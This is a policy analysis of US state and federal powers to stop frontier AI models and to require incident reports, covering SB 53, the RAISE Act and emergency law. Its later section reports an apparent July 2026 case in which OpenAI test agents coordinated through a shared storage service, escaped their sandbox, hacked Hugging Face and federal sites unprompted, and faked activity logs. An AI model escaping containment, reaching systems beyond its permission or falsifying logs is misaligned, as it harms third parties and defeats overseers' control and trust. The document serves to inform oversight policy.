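The SAFE AI Act is broader but at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19 and are still asking experts for comments on the text. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also create what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies would get due process, and the act would be a floor that states could exceed.

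In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a narrower proposal, a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The draft defines catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026).

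### California's plan

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The order does not let anyone stop a model, despite headlines about a kill switch. It told the state's Government Operations Agency, working with Cal OES and outside experts, to recommend changes in the law by November 16. It lists four ideas to consider. One is to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organization regularly check that it works. The others are auditors stationed inside the labs, outside verification of companies' safety documents, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control.

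SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his later change of mind to public alarm over the technology and reports that he suggested a special session of the legislature.

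The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its proposals go further than a switch controlled by a company: developers would have to prepare containment protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI alignment scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

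All of this needs legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Even if a law passed quickly, it would have to wait for inspectors, because the executive order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the application process for independent verification organizations. A proposed ballot initiative may offer another route. It would create a state commission able to issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office.

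### What governors can already do

California's governor might be able to order an AI model stopped under an existing law, the state's Emergency Services Act. The governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people or property within the state in extreme peril, and the act lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor may then use all of the state's police power in the affected area and issue orders with the force of law. In 2021 a state appeals court confirmed that these orders can make new rules as well as suspend existing ones.

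In the utility attack, if California were one of the six states, the governor could proclaim an emergency and order a San Francisco developer to cut off the model that the gang was using. I expect a state judge would uphold the order if it were short and backed by evidence. Violating an emergency order is a misdemeanor with a maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine and six months in jail. That is a small penalty for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the state would also have to ask a judge for an injunction. The state would have a weaker case for an order against the escaped model. If the model had so far only copied itself to computers in Ohio, it would be hard to show extreme peril within California.

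Most other governors have similar powers on paper, but few have a frontier developer in their state. Courts have also become less tolerant of open-ended emergency laws, such as the one Michigan's Supreme Court struck down in October 2020. A governor with no developer in the state could still order state agencies to stop using a model.

### Whether one state can stop a service used in all fifty

An AI company that received a state shutdown order would almost certainly challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have long inferred this doctrine from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from interfering too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law.

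The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would have to change their barns or lose the California market. The producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, reasoning that many valid state laws affect businesses elsewhere and that the doctrine mainly exists to stop states from favoring their own businesses. A shutdown order against a California company would not favor California businesses, so it would pass that test easily.

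The order would still have to pass the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which its burden on interstate commerce can't be clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. *Pike* also involved an order to a single company. An Arizona official had told a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of shipping them to its plant in California. Complying would have required a new $200,000 facility. The Court struck the order down because Arizona would have gained only a better reputation for its melons. The producers in *Ross* also lost on this test, but the justices disagreed about why, and six of them wanted to keep it.

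*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) is a closer match. An Illinois law let a state official block a takeover offer to a company's shareholders across the country. The Court struck down the law even though the company was in Illinois, because the burden of letting one state stop a nationwide deal outweighed the benefit to Illinois.

California would have a better case than Illinois did. It would be preventing deaths or blackouts, and many of the victims would be its own residents. Its order would also govern work done by staff and managers in California. I think a court would probably uphold a short emergency order backed by specific evidence, but probably not a permanent ban on offering a model anywhere that rests on a general fear of what it might do.

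Other states have less reach. Ohio can order a developer to stop serving customers in Ohio, and under *Ross* such an order is fairly safe. If it told a Californian company to stop serving Texans, it would be regulating transactions with no connection to Ohio, which even the *Ross* majority treated as a separate and harder case. In practice, though, a company that could not quickly tell who was in Ohio might switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did when it received an order about foreigners.

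### When the two governments disagree

In the pathogen case, California might order a San Francisco developer to stop the model that helped the attacker while federal scientists are using the same model to design a test for the disease. A state can't regulate the federal government directly. It can usually apply ordinary laws to federal contractors, but not in a way that gives it control over federal work. In 2022 a federal appeals court blocked California from applying its ban on private detention centers to a company holding immigrants for the federal government, because the ban would have given the state a veto over a federal program.

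Federal officials could also use the Defense Production Act, this time for something close to its purpose, by ordering the company to keep serving federal laboratories ahead of all other customers. The act protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with such orders, so California could not fine the developer for obeying. Trump set a precedent during the Covid pandemic. In April 2020, after outbreaks had closed a number of meatpacking plants, some at the urging of local health officials, he signed an order under the act intended to keep the plants running. The Agriculture Department then pressed for them to reopen but issued no binding orders.

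California's order would therefore probably hold for the public but not for federal users. The company could comply with both governments by keeping a restricted version running for the laboratories. But unless the state had written that exception in advance, company lawyers would have to work it out during the outbreak, while California threatened the company for running the model and the federal government threatened it for stopping.

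The reverse conflict is harder for a state. During the utility attack, Washington might order a developer to withdraw the model the gang is using while a seventh state's security team is relying on the same model to find flaws in the state's water systems before the gang does. The governor can't tell the company to ignore a valid federal order. The state could sue, but states generally can't sue the federal government just to protect their residents. It would have to show an injury of its own, such as losing a service it had paid for. If the order was an export control, the state would face the same barrier to review as Anthropic.

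A lawsuit could also take too long. The fastest of the major Covid rulings took three weeks from filing, longer than the June directive lasted, although a judge can issue a temporary order in days. The state needs an exemption, and the GPT-5.6 release suggests how it might get one. If the federal government can vet organizations for early access to a model, it can also keep a list of organizations that retain access after a stop, and a state water agency would want to be on that list before the attack.

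Under the anti-commandeering rule, the federal government could not order the state to help, for example by having state police check that universities and hospitals had stopped using the model. This limit matters little for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off centrally, but a great deal for one that anyone can download.

### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the weights, run the model and change it. Once thousands of people have done this, an order to the developer accomplishes almost nothing. SB 1047 accordingly limited its full shutdown provision to models that the developer still controlled.

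Federal law has a similar gap. Export control regulations generally do not apply to software that its owner has published openly. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished federal framework explicitly leaves open models alone once they are released. The best open models are now Chinese, and one of Axios' sources pointed out that Chinese companies have no reason to care about staying on good terms with Washington.

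Officials could still ask or order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. That would slow down casual users and anyone who needed a lot of rented computing power, but it would not stop a criminal gang that had already saved a copy. If the gang in the utility attack were using a downloaded model, the response would depend on patching the water systems and finding the attackers.

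### Objections to a shutdown power

Critics say the proposed triggers are too vague. Bureau of AI, a website for corporate risk managers, points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret them under pressure. Regulators could reduce the vagueness by defining levels of danger in advance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science and security agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. The law also already tolerates some vagueness. In *Hodel*, the mining companies argued that the standard of imminent danger to the public was too vague, but the Supreme Court found it specific enough.

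A fixed number like the one in Anthropic's draft seems more precise than it is. The figure describes a risk that officials would act to prevent, so it is a little unfair to accuse the company of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, as Tech Times UK reports some critics did. But officials would have to forecast the harm, and in the first hours nobody could say whether an escaped model was likely to injure 5 people or 5,000. A trigger based on what has already happened, such as a model running outside its developer's control for more than a few hours, would be easier to apply.

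Abuse is the more serious worry, because the June directive has already raised it. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months over limits on the military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive continued that dispute. It calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and warned that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. A governor could also misuse the power. Newsom attacked the president when he announced his plans, and a future governor could threaten a developer over its politics.

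Defenders of a shutdown law reply that Commerce acted without one, using rules that required neither an explanation nor a hearing. A new law could require written reasons, a hearing within days, an expiry date and court review of the evidence. I find this persuasive only if officials could no longer use the old rules instead. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act and left the export rules as they are, an official who wanted to avoid scrutiny could still use them.

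The last objection is that stopping a model hurts people who depend on it. Bureau of AI advises companies to find out what would break if a provider's model became unavailable, which implies that many don't know. The people cut off could include the hospitals and utilities that the order was meant to protect, and some may be using the model to defend themselves, like the seventh state's security team. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act allows for slowing a model down as well as stopping it. In the utility attack, that might mean blocking new accounts and automated agents while existing hospital customers kept their service. Developers can distinguish between customers this way only if they have recorded in advance which are hospitals and which are water companies.

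## Who is told about an incident, and when

In 2020 a positive Covid test in Houston had to pass through a state or local government before the CDC could count it. State law required the laboratory or the doctor to tell the health department. Staff there investigated the case, removed the patient's name and sent a record to the CDC. No federal law required them to send it. States have reported diseases to the CDC voluntarily for decades, and *Printz* left it unclear whether Congress could require them to.

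### How the case counts went wrong

States counted COVID-19 cases and tests differently. On April 5, 2020, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, an association of the officials who track disease for the states, recommended a common case definition. A confirmed case required a positive genetic test for the virus, while a probable case could be identified from symptoms and contact with an infected person. Each state chose whether to adopt the definition. Some published only confirmed cases, and others published the total of confirmed and probable cases. In May, The Atlantic reported that the CDC and several states, including Texas and Georgia, had been adding antibody tests, which detect past infections, to their counts of tests for current infections. This made testing look more widespread than it was.

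Laboratories also reported in different formats, some through electronic links to health departments and others by spreadsheet or fax. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, some faxes ran to hundreds of pages, and staff typed the results into a database by hand. In March 2020 Congress let the health secretary require every laboratory to report test results, and from August the laboratories had to include details such as the patient's age and race. That power lapsed when the federal health emergency ended in May 2023.

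In California that summer, a late-July server outage and an expired security certificate on the link to a large commercial laboratory delayed as many as 300,000 records while officials were announcing a fall in cases. The state's public health director resigned days after the backlog came to light.

### The July 2020 switch

Hospitals reported their Covid patients and free beds by a different route. From March 2020 the federal government asked them to send daily figures to the National Healthcare Safety Network, which the CDC had used since 2005 to track infections that patients catch in hospitals. On Friday, July 10, the Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals to stop using it by the following Wednesday. They had to report instead through a portal belonging to TeleTracking, a private company, or through their state if it had federal approval to pass the figures on. The figures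 from both went into a new department database called HHS Protect. Officials said the CDC's system was too slow, and they wanted the figures quickly to decide which hospitals got remdesivir, a scarce Covid drug.

Several states lost information they depended on. Missouri's hospital association got its figures from the CDC's system, and when the association lost access, the state could not update its hospital numbers. The CDC's public hospital data disappeared for a day, then came back without updates. For weeks, volunteers who compiled state and federal totals found gaps they could not explain.

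In September the department made daily reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, programs few hospitals can do without. By winter its data were more complete than the CDC's had been in the spring. In December 2022 it moved hospital reporting back to the CDC's system.

The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2021 that the federal government was still relying on incomplete and inconsistent data, and recommended that a committee of experts work out common reporting standards. In August 2021 it described how repeated changes in what data the federal government asked for, and how to send it, had burdened hospitals and state officials. In June 2022 it reported that the health department had still not built a network that Congress ordered in 2006 to let federal, state and local officials see the same information about a health emergency.

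### What California requires

Developers usually hold the first information about an AI incident, and a few state laws now oblige them to share it. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
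- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke the behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

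Most of this definition applies only after somebody has been hurt. The pathogen case would qualify once enough people fell ill, but only if the developer learned of its model's role and the attacker could not have found much the same information publicly. The utility attack is harder to classify, because lost sales during a blackout may not count as property damage. The escaped model would not qualify if it had copied itself to other computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

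Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly than California does, as an event that caused or could have caused harm. The argument for California's narrower definition is that a small office can give proper attention to a few serious reports. But the Governor cites only dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a small office could read that many reports. The state's November recommendations would expand the reporting duty.

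A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so a danger that has not yet hurt anyone will usually not trigger it. The developer can make the 24-hour report to any suitable police or public safety agency, so Cal OES may hear about the most urgent cases two weeks after the police do.

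The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may add to the report later but does not have to.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also give the governor and the legislature an anonymized yearly summary, though there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which ones it describes.

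Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In the escaped model case, such a summary might be the only information the state had received about the model. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know, and the clause that lets it share incident reports does not mention them.

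SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules then satisfies California's by following them, even if they don't require it to report anything to California. If Congress passed the incident reporting duty in the SAFE AI Act and Cal OES designated it, developers could stop reporting to the state, and Cal OES would learn of an incident only if a federal official chose to tell it. Cal OES can avoid this by refusing to designate any federal rule until the federal government agrees to forward the reports it receives.

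### New York, Illinois and the federal cyber rules

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that follows a designated federal rule to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal government. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. That period starts once a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. Each large developer must also register a main contact and two backups, which would help officials reach the company outside business hours.

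The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, MeriTalk reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The version of the bill that the state Senate first passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's definition and its list of people who may receive a report.

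The closest federal equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It covers organizations that suffer cyberattacks, such as power companies and hospitals, but not the developers of the models that attackers use. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered organizations will have to report a substantial incident to the agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing the final rule.

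| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; any appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Optional: governor, legislature, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | New office in the Department of Financial Services; any appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Optional: any other government body |
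| Illinois act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and attorney general; any appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Optional: same list as California (Senate version) |
| Federal CIRCIA (once the final rule takes effect) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organization, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Required: other federal agencies within 24 hours; states get anonymized reports on attacks and trends |

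The three states have avoided one of the main problems of 2020 by copying a single definition of a critical safety incident. But California's reports go to an emergency agency and New York's go to a financial regulator, and neither has to share them with the other.

### One report, from the developer outward

Suppose that the gang in the utility attack is using a model from a San Francisco developer, that the attack begins on a Friday night, and that all three state laws are in force. The developer's information could stop at any of these points:

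1. **Noticing.** The gang's agents look like paying customers who are testing software for flaws. Until someone at the developer connects those accounts with the blackouts, there is nothing to report.
2. **Deciding that it qualifies.** On Sunday nobody knows whether the damage will pass $1 billion or how many people are hurt. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still arguing about whether it has one can also argue that the deadline has not begun.
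3. **Choosing whom to call.** If hospitals are running out of generator fuel, the developer may have to tell an authority within 24 hours. A call to the FBI would probably be enough. Cal OES could wait another two weeks, although New York and Illinois should hear within 72 hours.
4. **Review.** Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so.
5. **Passing it to Washington.** Cal OES may do this but does not have to. An official who hesitates can point to four kinds of risk that the law requires them to consider, and to nothing in it that tells them to hurry.
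6. **Passing it to another state.** California's list of recipients does not include other states, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. New York's office may send a report to any government. But New York's exemption from public records requests binds only New York agencies, so Ohio's records law would govern a copy in Ohio.
7. **Coming back from Washington.** If the FBI has the developer's report, no general law requires it to tell the governors of the six states. CISA has to share what it learns from utilities with states, but in anonymized form.

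Meanwhile, the utilities would be telling CISA what happened to their control systems. CISA would know which companies the gang had attacked, and Cal OES might know which model it was using, but each agency might lack the other's information. Someone has to combine this information before anyone can warn the next water company, and at present that depends on officials who happen to know each other.

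### Sorting the reports

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that how California triages information about AI incidents is one of the early decisions that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. It also calls for the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cal OES seems receptive to the report, since one of its co-authors, Michael Chen, now works there.

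Developers and members of the public report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center also enrolls the state's public bodies in a national network for sharing information about cyber threats. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's, which sets a rough order of priority. That order could be wrong in the escaped model case, where the first person to notice may be a technician at a hosting company who finds an unfamiliar program running on the servers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which led to SB 53, recommended voluntary reports from users alongside compulsory ones from developers, but the voluntary reports are of little use if nobody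 reads them promptly.

Wei and Heim put the policy goal first in their list of design choices. A system meant for learning can spend months on each report, and much of SB 53 fits that purpose. For emergency response, Cal OES would do better to sort reports by whether the incident is ongoing and whether anyone outside the company can act on it. An incident that ended last month can go to the analysts, but if a model is still attacking water systems, Cal OES should phone CISA and the other affected states the same day.

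Having to weigh trade secrets and security need not slow this down, because Cal OES could agree with each developer in advance to share only certain details in an emergency, such as the model's name, how the attack works and how to recognize it. Developers might object that sharing reports more widely will lead to more leaks and discourage companies from reporting. Companies are less likely to hold back reports here than in a voluntary system, because under SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. That is a small fine for a company of this size, but few would want the publicity of being sued for hiding an attack on a water supply.

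### The cryptography disclosure

As far as the public record shows, the federal government knew before the states did that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. On December 5, 2026, the companies wrote in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They are not publishing the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before the public did.

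Three days earlier, on December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had publicly announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. It told them to remove several older methods but did not say that any had been broken. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that the warnings caused confusion. Experts told businesses that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still switch quickly.

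There is no public evidence that anyone told the states beforehand. The companies' statement does not mention them, and the NSA aimed its guidance mainly at national security systems and their contractors. On November 12, the association of state chief information officers was still urging its members to prepare for quantum computers it expected within the next decade (Quinlan 2026, *NASCIO*). That suggests the association had not heard, although a few state officials could have known and kept quiet.

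Nobody had a legal duty to tell the states. Finding a cryptographic flaw during a test was not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive their developers. If a company had treated the findings as a catastrophic risk from internal use, they might have appeared in a quarterly summary to Cal OES. Cal OES would then have had to limit access to that summary to a few of its staff.

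There were good reasons to tell only a few people. A leak could have shown attackers where to look before anyone could switch, and the remedy is public and the same for everyone. But states run unemployment systems, court records and child welfare databases, and their files stay sensitive for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Replacing the encryption also takes time and money. Federal agencies have had deadlines since June, when an executive order gave them until 2030 to protect their most important systems. In most states the budget year starts in July and agencies submit their requests the previous fall, so a warning in October would have been much more useful than one in December.

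Washington could have given that warning without revealing the weaknesses. Anthropic had shared separate findings, about a different kind of cryptography, with outside cryptographers before publishing them, so early notice to trusted people outside the federal government is possible. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors security clearances for some state officials. It could have told one of them in each state that the schedule was about to move up and which systems to replace first.

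## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is the closest real event so far to the escaped model case. The attack injured nobody, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the known losses as some internal datasets and several credentials. Even so, federal and state officials had to find out what had happened, work out whether any law required a report, and decide what to do about the company.

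### From the first signs to the announcement

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to May. The company was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and it had cut many agents off from the internet and from each other. On May 12 an agent left a note in a shared storage service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others added notes, and by May 26 some agents had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. The managers who handled the security response in July did not understand what the messages meant.

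On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd network traffic. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the storage service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Some of the tasks in the hacking test may have no solution, and some agents guessed that Hugging Face held the answers. From July 10 to July 13, without any human telling them to attack anyone, they broke in using unknown software flaws and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and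 700 had joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion. When they tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers. The same filters could block a state security team that plans to use a commercial model to respond to an attack.

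On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking the company's own network. A day later the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident".

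OpenAI stopped training and running the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version. No government is known to have ordered either shutdown, whereas the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

### Further incidents

More cases became public over the next two months. On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website.

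In August, former officials and security experts warned in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that old systems and contractors could let AI agents into government networks in the same way. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two of the cases. Agents found keys for retrieving Education Department data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

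Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The same week, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but no law requires the federal government to share that information with the states.

### Who told which government

Hugging Face was the first to alert the authorities, reporting the break-in by July 16 to law enforcement agencies it did not name. Reuters' sources said OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's account of its initial response lists contacts with Hugging Face, the maker of the storage service, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no government agency.

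| Government body | How it learned | When | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Report of the break-in, probably from Hugging Face | By July 19 | What the FBI did, and whether it had traced the attack to OpenAI |
| White House science office | A briefing for its director, Michael Kratsios | Around July 21 | Who briefed him, and whether it was before the announcement |
| Cal OES | Unclear; it was discussing the attack by August 10 | Unclear | Whether OpenAI contacted it privately |
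| Attorneys general of other states | Apparently from public statements | From July 21 | Whether any of them had earlier notice |
| California attorney general | Public statements, then subpoenas | July to November | The full list of incidents |
| Education Department and SEC | Warnings from OpenAI about their own websites | By September 25 | How long OpenAI had known |

Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported the Kratsios briefing. In early August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote a letter basing their concerns on "facts already in the public record", which suggests the states knew roughly as much as anyone who had read OpenAI's announcement.

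OpenAI's warnings to the two federal agencies in September are the clearest case of a developer directly alerting a government. But it warned them as owners of the affected websites, much as it had told Hugging Face in July. A state whose own systems were unaffected would not have received such a warning.

### Why California's reporting law did not apply

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local does not quote him on which part of the law's definition of a reportable incident decided this, but it was probably the loss-of-control clause, which applies only to incidents "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody had died or been hurt.

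The other clauses did not fit easily either. Nobody took the models' weights, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophic risk. The deception clause came closest to fitting, but it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Because the test they were taking measured hacking skill, not willingness to deceive OpenAI, the state could have argued that the exemption for evaluations did not apply. It would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and Cal OES evidently did not think it had.

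The legislature had deliberately narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In a press release promoting the bill on the California State Senate website, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had given "loss of model control" as an example of what developers would have to report. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrower law, saying it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

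Wiener replied that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance when a model acted on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have had 72 hours to report them to the attorney general.

A wider law, though, would have gained the state little time on the attack itself. OpenAI went public two days after the July 19 alert. If the attack had counted under SB 53, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A wider law would have mattered more for the earlier signs, such as the forbidden internet access in May and the takeover of the storage service in early July. But someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognize them as worth reporting, and the people in charge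 did not.

Mission Local asked the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 whether they regretted it. Most declined to comment or did not respond, while Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret it. Khanna said Congress should regulate AI instead, through a federal safety institute, but Congress had not passed such a law by the time the agents got out.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

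By August 22, less than two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before its passage, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's request for a broader reporting duty was partly self-interested, since the company was already answering questions from several states and the duty would also bind competitors that had disclosed less. That is not a reason to reject it, because a company that has just been through an incident knows which events the law missed, and a duty on every developer removes the penalty for being the only one to disclose. Newsom's September executive order also moved toward broader reporting by asking for advice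 on covering loss of control, but the legislature has not yet changed the definition.

### Separate investigations

State attorneys general acted without waiting for the federal government. On August 3 Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In a letter that week, state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal consumer protection and privacy laws. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in a separate investigation into whether weak safety controls had violated Alabama's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

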